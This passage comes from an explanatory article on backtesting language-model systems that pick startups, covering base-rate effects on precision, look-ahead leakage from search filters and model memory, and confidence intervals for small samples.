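Some researchers deliberately build datasets with a higher share of successes than the market has. VCBench includes 810 successful founders. Chen and colleagues estimate that the market produced about 45,000 comparable startups, so a 1.9% success rate would mean about 855 successes. If each successful founder represents a different company, VCBench includes nearly all the successes but less than a fifth of the other companies. Chen and colleagues call the dataset representative because it covers a fifth of the market, but its share of successes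 is almost five times the market's.

Qu (2026) made a similar choice in *From Ideas to Actions*, which tests a system that judges business ideas by their market and their protection from competitors. The cohort was 37,569 AI-related companies founded between 2010 and 2024. Qu counted a company as a success if it had gone public, been acquired or reached a Series B or later round. A company counted as a failure if it had closed, or if it was still active but had no Series A at least five years after both its founding and its last funding. By these rules, 4.09% succeeded, 42.92% failed and 53.00% were ambiguous.

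The base rate is 4.1% if a tester counts all the ambiguous companies as failures, but 8.7% if the tester drops them. Qu dropped them and then drew a benchmark of 96 successes and 300 failures, which raised the rate to 24.2%.

There is good reason to oversample successes, because a random sample of 396 companies from the cohort would have contained only about 16, too few for a useful comparison of systems. But oversampling also makes a system's precision higher on the benchmark than it would be in the cohort, as Qu acknowledges.

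### Converting precision to another base rate

A tester can estimate how precision would change with the base rate. Suppose a system has a recall of R and picks a share F of all failures, which is its false positive rate. If the base rate is b, correct picks make up R × b of all companies and wrong picks make up F × (1 − b). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a pick succeeds:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = (R ÷ F) × (b ÷ (1 − b))

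This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, the same calculation that gave company A its 10.9% chance. The likelihood ratio here is R ÷ F. If it stays the same in another population, it cancels out:

new odds of success = old odds of success × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had a precision of 29.1% on VCBench, which is odds of 0.410. The base rates are 9% on VCBench and 1.9% in the real market, which are odds of 0.0989 and 0.0194. At the real market's base rate, the odds that a pick succeeds would be 0.410 × 0.0194 ÷ 0.0989, or 0.080, which gives a precision of about 7.4%. Roughly one pick in 13 would succeed, instead of nearly one in three.

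The same calculation can convert a precision measured in the market to VCBench's higher base rate. Chen and colleagues report that 5.6% of the companies top-tier investors pick succeed, in a market where the base rate is 1.9%. At VCBench's base rate of 9%, that becomes about 23%. Chen and colleagues got about 26% by multiplying 9% by the investors' lift of 2.9, although they warn elsewhere that precision does not scale linearly. The error is larger at higher precisions. Linear scaling would turn a precision of 25% in the market into an impossible 118% on VCBench.

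With the correct conversion, GPT-4o leads the investors by more, with 29% against 23% on VCBench, or 7.4% against 5.6% in the market. This comparison still assumes that both chose from similar companies, which is doubtful.

The base rate can change which model ranks first. The table applies the conversion to three of the nine models and leaves their recall unchanged.

| Model | Recall | Precision at 9% | Precision at 1.9% | F0.5 at 9% | F0.5 at 1.9% |
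|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.2% | 29.1% | 7.4% | 0.251 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 53.7% | 18.5% | 0.162 | 0.111 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.0% | 59.1% | 22.1% | 0.118 | 0.097 |

On VCBench, GPT-4o had the highest F0.5 of the nine models and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest. At the market's base rate, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 would score higher than GPT-4o, because failures are so common there that a model has to be much more selective. GPT-5 found only about 35 successes and DeepSeek-V3 about 24, so the new order is uncertain.

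The same conversion shows that a change in the funding market can lower a system's precision even if the system remains just as good at telling successes from failures. A system with 10% precision on the Product Hunt launches of 2020 would have about 4% on those of 2022.

*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) describes a remedy from research on recognising objects in images, where some kinds of object are much rarer than others. Researchers recalculate every precision at the same ratio of positive to negative cases before comparing them. Testers of investment systems could do the same if their tests share a definition of success. The adjustment doesn't make forecasts of a Series A comparable with forecasts of a $500 million company, because it corrects only for differences in base rate.

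### When error rates change too

The conversion assumes that the likelihood ratio stays the same, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) studied a program that scans share-index futures for sudden price moves to detect economic announcements. The share of its detections that were correct fell from 100% when every date tested was a real announcement date to 91% when 82% of the dates were real, and to 18.3% when 10.5% were.

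Averaging the two high figures would have given an expected precision of 95.5% on the last group of dates. The formula gave 17.7%, very close to the true figure. But Huang, Wan and Ou used the recall they had measured in each group, which ranged from 66% to 90%. Their result shows how much the base rate matters, but not that error rates carry over from one group to another.

Mu, Ternasky and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Induction*, tested a written checklist for picking founders at two base rates. At 9.1%, 120 of its 300 picks (40%) succeeded across eight tests. At 1.96%, 26 of 209 (12.4%) succeeded across four tests. For the lower base rate, the conversion predicts 11.8% and linear scaling predicts 8.6%. Mu and colleagues averaged the precision of the separate tests and found that lift rose from about 5 to 8.8, which they took as a sign that the method works better when successes are rare.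 Most of that rise occurs because lift increases when the base rate falls and error rates stay the same.

The agreement is encouraging but not a strong check, because precision in the four tests at the lower rate ranged from 6.8% to 30.8%. Both sets of tests also used founders from the same pool, so there was little reason for the error rates to change.

*Rule Forest* (Griffin, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides a better check. It uses VCBench's definition of success on a dataset of 8,204 founders, of whom 158 (1.9%) succeeded. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 7.9%, close to the 7.6% predicted by converting its VCBench result to the 1.9% success rate. Another OpenAI model, o3, had a precision of 7.7%, well below the predicted 12.6%. In this test, o3's prompt included four examples, and it found 19.6% of the successes, compared with 7.0% on VCBench. It was selecting founders much less strictly,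 which usually lowers the likelihood ratio.

Error rates can also change because the cases are different, which doctors call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives an invented example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares infected hospital patients with orthopaedic patients, who are easy to tell apart, and finds that the test is right for 97% of each group. If 10% of a family doctor's patients have an infection, those figures imply that 78% of positive results are correct. A second study uses the general population, where many cases are borderline. The test detects only 72% of infections and clears 92% of healthy people, so at the same 10% base rate, just 50% of positive results are correct.

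Like the hospital study, VCBench leaves out the middling cases, which here are companies that did fairly well. In the real market, a model would also have to reject the founders of those companies, who probably look more like successful founders than the failed ones do. GPT-4o's precision there could easily be below 7.4%. Griffin and colleagues defined failure in much the same way, so their results cannot show how large this effect is.

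Qu's ambiguous companies raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. On the benchmark, the system picked 62 of the 96 successes and 37 of the 300 failures, a precision of 62.6%. At the cohort's success rate, leaving out the ambiguous companies, precision would be about 33%. If the ambiguous companies all count as failures and the system picks them as often as it picks clear failures, precision falls to about 18%. The system would probably pick them more often, since they are still in business, which would lower precision further. Some of them will eventually succeed, which would raise it.

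## Keeping the outcome out of the data and the model

Look-ahead bias occurs when information from after the decision date gets into a backtest. The information can come from the data, for example when a company's profile mentions a funding round it had not yet raised on that date, or from the language model, whose training text may include news of the company's success. A tester has to deal with each route separately, because using only old documents does not remove what the model learned in training, and a model that learned nothing about the period can still find the outcome through a web search.

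### Data from after the decision

Bae and colleagues used the announcement date of each company's first funding round as the decision date and tried to limit DIALECTIC to earlier information. They took descriptions, industries and team details from a copy of Crunchbase dated 24 January 2022, and used a copy from September 2025 only to identify which companies had succeeded. For company homepages, they used the Internet Archive's last copy from before the announcement. They also put a date filter on DIALECTIC's web searches, which used a Perplexity service.

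The Crunchbase copy is too recent for some companies. If a company announced its first round in February 2021, its profile dates from eleven months after the decision. Bae and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is unlikely to matter, because the fields are mostly static and contain no information about later funding. That is probably true of a founder's education but less certain for the list of team members and their current roles, since a company that was doing well may have hired several senior people in those months.

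The search filter is a bigger worry because it can let later information through. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo with 393 forecasting questions that already had answers. They limited each search to pages from before the question opened, collected about 100 pages per question, and had a language model grade each page for information from after that date. At least one page contained a major clue for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

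Some pages had changed since they first appeared. A missile database from 2017, for example, listed launches up to 2023. Other pages showed an old article next to links to new ones, or gave a false date for their last update. An omission can also reveal the answer. If a timeline of US–Iran relations runs to 2025 and mentions no war, there was no war by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much such pages help by giving 93 questions from 2025 to a model whose training data ended earlier. Its Brier score was 0.244 without documents and 0.242 with clean ones, hardly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. With pages that contained major clues or the answer, the score improved to 0.108. Such pages would improve the score less in an ordinary backtest, because the experiment used only questions for which the search had found the answer.

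The audit did not cover Perplexity, so its filter's leak rate is unknown. On both audited search engines, leaks were most common for the oldest cutoffs. About 46% of Google's pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% for 2025, and most of DIALECTIC's decision dates fall in the older period. DIALECTIC limits this leakage by returning only the titles and short extracts of up to five pages per search, and by prompting the model to search for industries rather than specific companies. Even so, an extract about an industry can reveal which products later became popular.

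Murphy also uses a date filter and adds three safeguards. A language model checks the results for leaks, the system's other tools return only data from before the cutoff, and the system blocks pages that state the answers. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a copy of the web saved at the time, though they did not test this. It works only if someone saved the relevant pages, which is less likely for a small startup than for an election.

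The mere existence of a web page can also leak the outcome, because successful companies attract press coverage while failed ones often disappear from the web. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes a system that caps a company's scores on factual topics, such as sales and market size, unless the model finds outside support. The system was backtested on a UK fund manager's past investments without limiting the searches by date. The model found outside support for 64% of the factual topics for investments that later more than doubled in value, but 38% for those that the fund wrote off. Some of this gap may have existed when the fund invested, because stronger companies may already have had more outside evidence, but a search of today's web can't establish how much.

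Numerical data can have the same problem. PHBench's features include the number of followers a product's makers have on Product Hunt. Ihlamur and colleagues collected those counts in 2026 for launches going back to 2019, and founders may have gained followers because their companies raised money. Removing the follower data lowered average precision on the validation set by 0.008, but with only 53 successes, that drop could be due to chance. The leak is also uneven, because the counts include about seven years of growth after a 2019 launch but only months after a recent one. This may explain part of the fall in average precision between older and newer launches.

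### What GPT-5 mini could know

DIALECTIC used an August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini. OpenAI's *GPT-5 mini* page lists a knowledge cutoff of 31 May 2024. The companies in the backtest had all announced their first rounds by February 2023, so the model's training data could have included about one to three years of their later history, including Series A rounds and closures. It could not have included rounds between June 2024 and September 2025, which also count as successes.

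A tester can use that gap as a check by splitting the successes at 31 May 2024 and comparing the share of each group that the system picks. A much higher share of the earlier group would suggest, but not prove, that the model had memorized those outcomes. Companies that grow fast may also be easier to spot, and the test set has only about 33 successes to split.

Bae and colleagues mention the risk from training data only for their single-prompt baseline, but the full system runs on the same model, so the risk applies to it too. The risk may even be greater, because the full system's inputs include the names of the company and its team. If the training data included a company's Series A, the model could give more favourable answers about the team, write better arguments for investing and grade those arguments more generously.

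The baseline also depends on this process, because it starts from the same kind of fact base. If memory affected the answers there, it would help both, so their similar precision is little evidence of whether memory helped either.

Nobody has measured how much GPT-5 mini recalls about small European startups. Newer models recall widely reported events fairly well. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on their recall of about 1,300 events from 2023 and 2024 that people had bet on. An answer scored 1 if the outcome and supporting details were right, 0.5 if only the outcome was right, and 0 if the model was wrong or could not recall the event. Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.87, depending on the model and topic. Some wrong answers were confident, so recall can also make a backtest look worse.

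Most seed-stage startups get far less coverage than those events did. But people write more about successful companies than about failed ones, so a model that recognizes a company's name has a clue that the company succeeded, even if it has not memorized the outcome.

### Hiding the founders' identities

One remedy is to remove details that would let a model recognise a company or founder. To build VCBench, Chen and colleagues removed names, places and dates from the founders' profiles. They replaced each university with its position in a world ranking, gave the length of each job as a range of years, and merged 314 industry labels into 61.

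They then tried to reverse their anonymisation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 to name 300 successful founders, who should be the easiest to recognise. Only Gemini could search the web. Separately, they had GPT-4o and o3 predict success from profiles with only the founder's name hidden.

| | Before full anonymisation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Founders identified with web search | 77.0% | 15.1% |
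| Founders identified offline | 17.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o: precision | 45.8% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o: recall | 20.0% | 16.2% |
| o3: precision | 51.7% | 42.4% |
| o3: recall | 20.6% | 7.0% |

GPT-4o's precision fell by more than a third. Because the fall was so large, Chen and colleagues suspect that most of it came from the loss of leaked information. But anonymising also removed facts that an investor would have had at the time, such as which companies a founder had worked for. An early job at a highly selective company may well predict success even if the founder was not in the model's training data. Unlike the original profiles, the anonymised ones also included whether founders had previously sold a company or listed one on the stock market.

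If both tests used all 9,000 founders, GPT-4o's correct picks fell from about 162 to 131 and its wrong picks rose from about 190 to 320, while o3's correct picks fell from about 167 to 57. Recognising successful founders would mostly have added correct picks, so o3's results fit better with a loss of recognition. Lost information may explain much of GPT-4o's fall in precision, or the model may have been rejecting founders it did not recognise.

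A tester could separate the two effects by repeating the comparison on founders whose outcomes came after the model's training data ended. Hiding these founders' names can remove only legitimate information, so a larger drop in performance on the older cases would suggest that the model had memorized their outcomes.

Anonymising can also remove the product and market information that a system like DIALECTIC needs to read. Ihlamur and colleagues removed all product names and descriptions before testing three Gemini models on PHBench, leaving only numbers. The best of the three had an average precision of 0.034, compared with 0.044 for a simple statistical model. This kind of test gives little evidence of how well a language model judges a startup it can read about.

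### How a few famous companies can inflate precision

Even an identification rate of 1.3% can matter when successes are rare. Suppose a system has no skill, but its model has memorized the outcomes of three of the 20 successes among the thousand startups. The system picks those three and 47 others at random. On average, 0.8 of the 47 succeed, so the expected precision is 3.8 out of 50, or 7.6%. That is almost the same as the 8% in the original example, even though the model has memorized the outcomes of only 0.3% of the companies.

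Shorter lists make the problem worse. If a list of ten contains the three companies the system has memorized and seven picked at random, its expected precision is 31% and its lift is nearly 16.

On VCBench, recognising founders would inflate precision most for the models that pick the fewest. The results for the benchmark's six parts imply that DeepSeek-V3 picked 42 of the 9,000 founders and that 24 of those 42 succeeded, or 57%. If the offline identification rate of 1.3% applied to all 810 successful founders, a model would recognise about 11 of them. If DeepSeek-V3 had picked 11 successful founders only because it recognised them, 13 of its other 31 picks would have succeeded, or 42%.

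This is close to a worst case, because the rate comes from a different DeepSeek model and recognised founders might have been good picks anyway. Chen and colleagues also examined a part of VCBench where precision was unusually high, and found no sign in the output that the models had identified anyone. In a separate test on 300 founders from that part, o3 identified 4.3%. The part contains only 135 successful founders, so most of the 300 were unsuccessful, and Chen and colleagues found unsuccessful founders about three times harder to identify. o3 therefore probably identified more than 4.3% of the successful founders in the test, while it picked only 7.0% of successful founders across the whole benchmark.

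### Testing for memories

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a way to measure a model's memory directly. They give the model the name of a listed company and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They add the probabilities the model assigns to "up" and "down". Since the question contains no news or financial data, a sum near 1 suggests that the model remembers the day, or answers as if it does. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after news of a large government loan, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of 99.99%.

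Llama's training data end in December 2023. The sum was at least 0.95 for about 23% of the cases from 2012 to 2023, but it never exceeded 0.5 in the 7,806 cases from 2024.

Remembering an outcome does not necessarily affect a forecast, so Gao and colleagues also had the model predict the next day's return from 91,357 news headlines to test whether its predictions were better where its memory was stronger. An increase of one standard deviation in the memory measure strengthened the link between prediction and return by about 32%. The effect disappeared in 2024, as expected if memory was the cause, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the memory measure was close to zero for every case that year, which left almost nothing to compare.

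Someone testing startup scores could ask the model whether a named company had raised a Series A by September 2025, with the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown". The questions would cost little, but the tester needs access to the model's answer probabilities. The method can show that memory affects forecasts, but not how much of the precision comes from memory. It also needs many cases, and with 259 startups it would detect only a very large effect.

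A simpler way to use the same question is to drop every company for which the model gives a definite answer and recalculate precision. This introduces its own bias, because the companies whose outcomes a model has memorized are probably the most prominent successes. Removing them could make even a system that doesn't rely on memorized outcomes look worse than it is.

### Correcting the output

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, describe FinCAD, a method that tries to suppress a language model's memories while it writes. A language model chooses each word by scoring all the possible next words. FinCAD calculates these scores twice, once with the financial data for a decision and once with a prompt designed to bring out the model's memories. It then uses the second set to reduce the influence of memory on the first, with a stronger correction on dates when the model's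 confidence about what happened seems unusually high.

The researchers had models trade the shares of five very large US companies in a backtest covering 2010 to 2020. With Qwen2.5-14B, the correction cut the portfolio's final value by 45.4% on average. In 2025, after Qwen's training data ended, the correction changed the final value by only 1.8%. For one much smaller company in the earlier period, the cut was 0.9% with Qwen but 18.8% with another model, Phi-4. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model has memorized nothing useful about less famous companies.

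Li, Wang and Ma also compared FinCAD with two simpler remedies, replacing company names and telling the models more firmly not to use later knowledge. They ranked 11 models by their backtest results for 2010 to 2020 and again by their results for 2025, which the models could not have memorized. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 without any remedy, 0.85 with FinCAD, 0.55 with replaced names and 0.48 with the firmer instruction. Eleven models and one later year are too few for firm conclusions, but the result gives no reason to rely on an instruction in the prompt.

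FinCAD removes only part of the bias and requires access to the model's scores for each word. Li, Wang and Ma tested it on models much smaller than the leading ones. It also lowered one model's score on a school mathematics test by 21 percentage points.

In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) adjust a large model's word scores using two small models, one trained on what the large model should forget and the other on what it should keep. The method made a 27-billion-parameter model much less likely to recall company mergers, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. The correction can become unstable if the small models use a different answer format from the large one. For startups, a tester would also have to collect texts about what happened to the companies to train the first small model.

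*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) offers a method for models that provide only text. A checker marks any evidence in a forecast that may date from after the cutoff, and the model must answer again without it. The final forecast uses only evidence that passed the check. The method would suit DIALECTIC, which writes down its facts, but it cannot catch a memory that makes the model more optimistic without appearing among its reasons.

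### Using models or cases without the overlap

The most thorough remedy is to use a model whose training text ends before the decision. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model from scratch for each year from 2013 to 2024, using web pages collected up to that year. They had the models rate 61,290 company headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 0.28 percentage points higher when the previous year's model rated each headline, and 0.33 points higher when the 2024 model rated them all.

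Yan and colleagues also found that the difference between the two models' ratings predicted a further 0.26 points per standard deviation, which they attribute to look-ahead bias. The figure may overstate the bias, because a second model's rating of the same headline could add some information even if neither model's training data included later events.

This approach produces weak models. Each took about 2,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip and has 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The models score about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, which is about the same as guessing. A model like that could hardly write and grade DIALECTIC's arguments, so a backtest with it would be weak evidence about the system that a fund would use.

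A tester can instead keep the capable model and use only companies that appeared after its training data ended. The model then cannot remember the outcomes, though the date filter on searches still has to work. However, few such companies have had time to succeed. For GPT-5 mini, the usable PHBench launches are those from June to October 2024, the only ones after the model's cutoff with a full 18 months of funding records. The public data contain 40 successes for all of 2024, so those five months would supply about 17 if successes were spread evenly over the year.

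Each new model leaves fewer successes to test on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* page gives a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, and by December 2026 no product launched after that date had been out for the 18 months allowed for reaching a Series A. A tester has to either record a current model's forecasts now and wait for the outcomes, or use an older model and work with about 17 successes.

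## Estimating precision from a handful of successes

In the earlier example, four of the system's 50 picks succeeded, a precision of 8%. Another 50 picks from similar companies might include two successes, or seven. One backtest therefore gives only a rough estimate of the true precision, which is the share that would succeed over a very long run of similar picks.

The standard approach treats every pick as having the same chance of success, regardless of how the other picks turn out. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. A confidence interval is the range of values for the true precision that fit the observed count reasonably well.

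### Exact and Wilson intervals

The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published the exact interval in 1934. Its lower limit is the true precision at which a system would have a 2.5% chance of getting at least as many successes as it did, and its upper limit is the true precision at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting that many or fewer. For four successes in 50 picks, the limits are 2.2% and 19.2%.

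The base rate in that example is 2%, so the system's true lift could be anywhere from 1.1 to 9.6. Fifty random picks would include four or more successes less than 2% of the time, so the test is fairly good evidence that the system beats random picking. But it can't show whether the system is only slightly better or nearly ten times as good.

Many papers use a simpler formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

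8% ± 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 50) = 0.5% to 15.5%

This formula works well for large samples but badly for small ones, because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed precision. If none of the picks succeed, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true values. The formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 cases per test, and less often with fewer cases.

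Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among others. It includes every possible true precision that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed precision, with the standard error calculated from that possible true value. The exact interval contains the true precision at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary.

| Picks | Successes | Precision | Exact interval | Wilson interval |
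|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 1% to 91% | 6% to 79% |
| 6 | 2 | 33% | 4% to 78% | 10% to 70% |
| 50 | 4 | 8% | 2% to 19% | 3% to 19% |

The choice between the two methods matters much less than the number of picks. The intervals below are exact unless stated otherwise.

### Two successes in six investments

Bae and colleagues compare DIALECTIC with the five funds' own investors, who backed six of the 259 companies. Two of the six succeeded. This precision of 33% is higher than the 25% base rate, but the confidence interval runs from about 4% to 78%, and six companies drawn at random would include at least two successes about 47% of the time. These data are too few to tell whether the investors did better than chance, so a system that matches their precision has not necessarily shown skill.

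The comparison on the test set is even weaker. Bae and colleagues put 129 companies in a validation set and 130 in a test set, and the investors had backed three companies in each. With three investments, precision can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The table shows the chance of each result for an investor whose true precision equals the base rate and for one whose true precision is twice the base rate.

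| Successes in three investments | True precision 25% | True precision 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 13% |
| 1 | 42% | 38% |
| 2 | 14% | 38% |
| 3 | 2% | 13% |

One success in three is almost equally likely for both investors, so it hardly helps to tell them apart.

Showing that two precisions match also takes more data than failing to find a difference between them. A tester has to decide how large a gap still counts as a match, then collect enough picks to rule out anything larger. If both true precisions were 33% and a gap of up to 10 percentage points counted as a match, the tester would need about 380 picks from the system and 380 from the investors to have an 80% chance of showing that the precisions match.

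### DIALECTIC's ranking compared with chance

Testing the whole ranking uses more of the data because it counts every success in the test set, not only those among the top few picks. Bae and colleagues report an AUC-PR of 0.2422 on the 130 test companies. To interpret that figure, a tester needs to know what a random ranking would score.

The 65 successes are split evenly, so the test set has 32 or 33. If it has 33, the base rate is 25.4%, slightly above the system's AUC-PR. For a sample of this size, the chance level is higher than the base rate when AUC-PR is calculated as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each success, going down the ranking from the top.

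Suppose the ranking is random and there is a success in tenth place. That company counts towards the precision of the top ten, and each of the nine companies above it has a 32 in 129 chance of being one of the other successes. The expected precision of the top ten is therefore (1 + 9 × 32/129) ÷ 10, or 32%. The same calculation gives 100% for a success in first place and 25.4% for one in last place. A success is equally likely to fall in any place, so the chance level is the average of these figures over all 130 places.

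Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derive a general formula. For a complete ranking of N companies with m successes, it becomes:

expected average precision = (1 ÷ N) × [N × (m − 1) ÷ (N − 1) + H × (N − m) ÷ (N − 1)]

H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N, which is about 5.45 for 130 companies. With 33 successes, the terms in the brackets are 32.25 and 4.10, and dividing their sum by 130 gives 0.280. With 32 successes, the result is 0.272.

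Manzhos and colleagues also give a formula for the variance, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.044 here. DIALECTIC's score is therefore a little less than one standard deviation below the chance level, and roughly four in five random rankings would score higher. A gap of that size is well within normal variation, so it isn't evidence that the system is worse than chance. But the system would have needed a score of about 0.37 to be clearly better than a random ranking.

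The exact chance level depends on how the software draws the curve between its points. Average precision uses steps, but some programs use straight lines, which would lower the chance level here to about 0.27 if no two companies had the same score.

Tied scores can matter much more. If a system gave all 130 companies the same score, its average precision would equal the base rate of 0.254. A program that draws a straight line from a precision of 1 at zero recall to 0.254 at full recall would give 0.627 for the same scores. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, applied ten programs to one classifier of blood cells and got six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684. They recommend that researchers name the program, its version and the method it uses.

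DIALECTIC's decision scores are whole numbers plus a constant, so some companies may be tied. Ties can lower the chance level of average precision towards the base rate, but not below about 0.254, which is still above 0.2422. Drawing straight lines across ties would usually have raised DIALECTIC's reported score. Allowing for ties does not make the result evidence of skill.

Bae and colleagues claim that DIALECTIC matches the investors' precision, but a random ranking could also match it by chance on the test set. By moving the cutoff, a fund can choose among 130 lists, from the top company alone to the whole test set. About three-quarters of random rankings would have a precision of at least one in three on at least one of those lists, often one with very few picks.

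Bae and colleagues claim that companies with higher scores are more likely to succeed, but the test set provides no evidence of this. Results were better on the validation set, but the team had used that set to choose the system's settings. The test doesn't rule out modest skill either, because 33 successes are too few to detect it reliably.

### Pooling the parts of VCBench

A small number of picks can be good evidence if the difference is large. Chen and colleagues published every model's precision and recall for each of VCBench's six parts. Each part has 135 successes, so we can use those percentages to calculate how many companies a model picked and how many of them succeeded. In the first part, DeepSeek-V3's recall was 5.2%, which is 7 successes. Its precision was 77.8%, so it made 9 picks in total.

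| Part | DeepSeek-V3: successes / picks | GPT-5: successes / picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 11 |
| 2 | 4 / 8 | 3 / 9 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 6 |
| 4 | 3 / 7 | 7 / 12 |
| 5 | 5 / 6 | 7 / 11 |
| 6 | 5 / 12 | 8 / 15 |
| Total | 24 / 42 | 35 / 64 |
| Pooled precision | 57.1% | 54.7% |
| Exact interval | 41% to 72% | 42% to 67% |

Both intervals are far above the benchmark's 9% base rate, so luck in which founders were sampled cannot explain either result, although memorized outcomes might partly explain them. Luck could explain which model ranked higher, because their intervals overlap almost completely. If the two sets of picks are treated as independent, the interval for the difference runs from about 17 points in GPT-5's favour to 22 points in DeepSeek-V3's.

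Bowyer and colleagues describe a way to calculate the probability that one model's true precision is higher than another's. The tester starts by assuming that every true precision from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, updates that assumption with each model's counts, and compares the two resulting distributions. Here, the probability that DeepSeek-V3's true precision is higher is only about 59%.

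DeepSeek-V3 picked nobody in the third part, so its precision there is undefined (zero divided by zero). Chen and colleagues averaged its precision over the other five parts, which gave 59.1%, but averaged its recall over all six. Counting the empty part as 0% would have lowered its average precision to 49.3%, below GPT-5's 53.7%, so the order of the two models depends on an arbitrary rule for one part.

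Pooling the counts avoids that problem because a part without picks adds nothing to either total. It also gives every pick the same weight. In an average over parts, DeepSeek-V3's six picks in the fifth part, with 83% precision, count as much as its 12 picks in the sixth, with 42% precision. Pooling reduces the gap in precision between the two models from 5.4 percentage points to 2.5.

### When none of the picks succeed

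If all of a system's picks fail, its observed precision is 0%, but its true precision may be well above that. With no successes in n picks, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true precision is about 3 ÷ n, because a system with that precision would have about a 5% chance of finding no successes. An exact two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7 ÷ n.

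After 50 failed picks, the true precision could still be 6%, three times the 2% base rate in the example. Fifty random picks would also contain no successes about 35% of the time. A fund that drops a system after 50 failures may therefore be giving up a good one.

The same rule applies to a claim that a system never misses a success. If the system picked all five successes in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 45%. The shortcut of 3 ÷ 5 would overstate this as 60%, because it is accurate only for about 20 or more successes.

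### The limits of resampling

The bootstrap is a popular way to calculate intervals without a formula. A computer draws a new sample from the test cases, putting each case back after drawing it, and recalculates the result. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

Bootstrap samples can contain only outcomes from the original sample, so if none of a system's picks succeeded, every bootstrap sample has no successes and the interval is 0% to 0%. For the investors' two successes in six picks, the bootstrap interval is 0% to 67%. A true precision of 0% is impossible because two of their companies succeeded, and the upper limit is 11 percentage points lower than the exact interval's.

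*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measures how often bootstrap intervals contain the true value for yes-or-no data. They contained it only 69% of the time with 15 cases, 80% with 30 and 91% with 100. On data from real evaluations, the figure for 15 cases was higher, at 86%. Bowyer and colleagues found a similar shortfall for simple proportions and F1. For F-scores, they suggest simulating plausible values for all four cells of the two-by-two table and recalculating the score each time.

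Estimates of precision can be unreliable even in a large test if it contains few successes. PHBench's validation set has 6,753 launches but only 53 successes. Ihlamur and colleagues point out that one more correct prediction raises the precision of the top 50 by two percentage points. The bootstrap interval for their best model's average precision was 0.052 to 0.225 on the validation set and 0.024 to 0.072 on the test set, which has 103 successes.

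The bootstrap is most useful for comparing two systems on the same companies. Some companies are hard for any system to judge, and recalculating both systems' results on each new sample cancels out much of that shared difficulty. Tang and Carson did this for DealsFlow with 142 investments, 43 of which the fund had written off. They measured how often a surviving investment scored higher than a written-off one. This happened in 70.9% of pairs (interval 62% to 79%) for the system with all its safeguards and 68.1% (interval 59% to 77%) for the same language model without them.

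Those intervals overlap almost entirely. The paired comparison, however, gave an improvement of between 0.6 and 5.0 points, so the safeguards probably helped a little on these deals. Tang and Carson also state that 43 write-offs allow an interval of roughly plus or minus 10 points for a single system, which is too wide to measure that system's performance precisely. Each configuration scored each deal only once, so the intervals don't fully account for how much the scores would change on a second run.

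PHBench shows why it helps to compare whole rankings. Among the top 50 launches in the test set, the best model found five successes and a simple statistical model found one, which Ihlamur and colleagues describe as five times the precision. If the two lists were independent and equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 20% of the time. The paired comparison of average precision uses all 103 successes and gives much stronger evidence that the best model ranks better, with a gain of 0.013 (interval 0.004 to 0.039).

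### Companies that share a market

All the intervals so far assume that companies succeed or fail independently of each other. Startups from the same year don't, because they seek funding in the same market, as the gap between Product Hunt's 2020 and 2022 launches showed. If a system makes all its picks in a boom year, many of them may succeed together, and the interval will be too narrow as a guide to other years.

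Statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent picks the data are worth:

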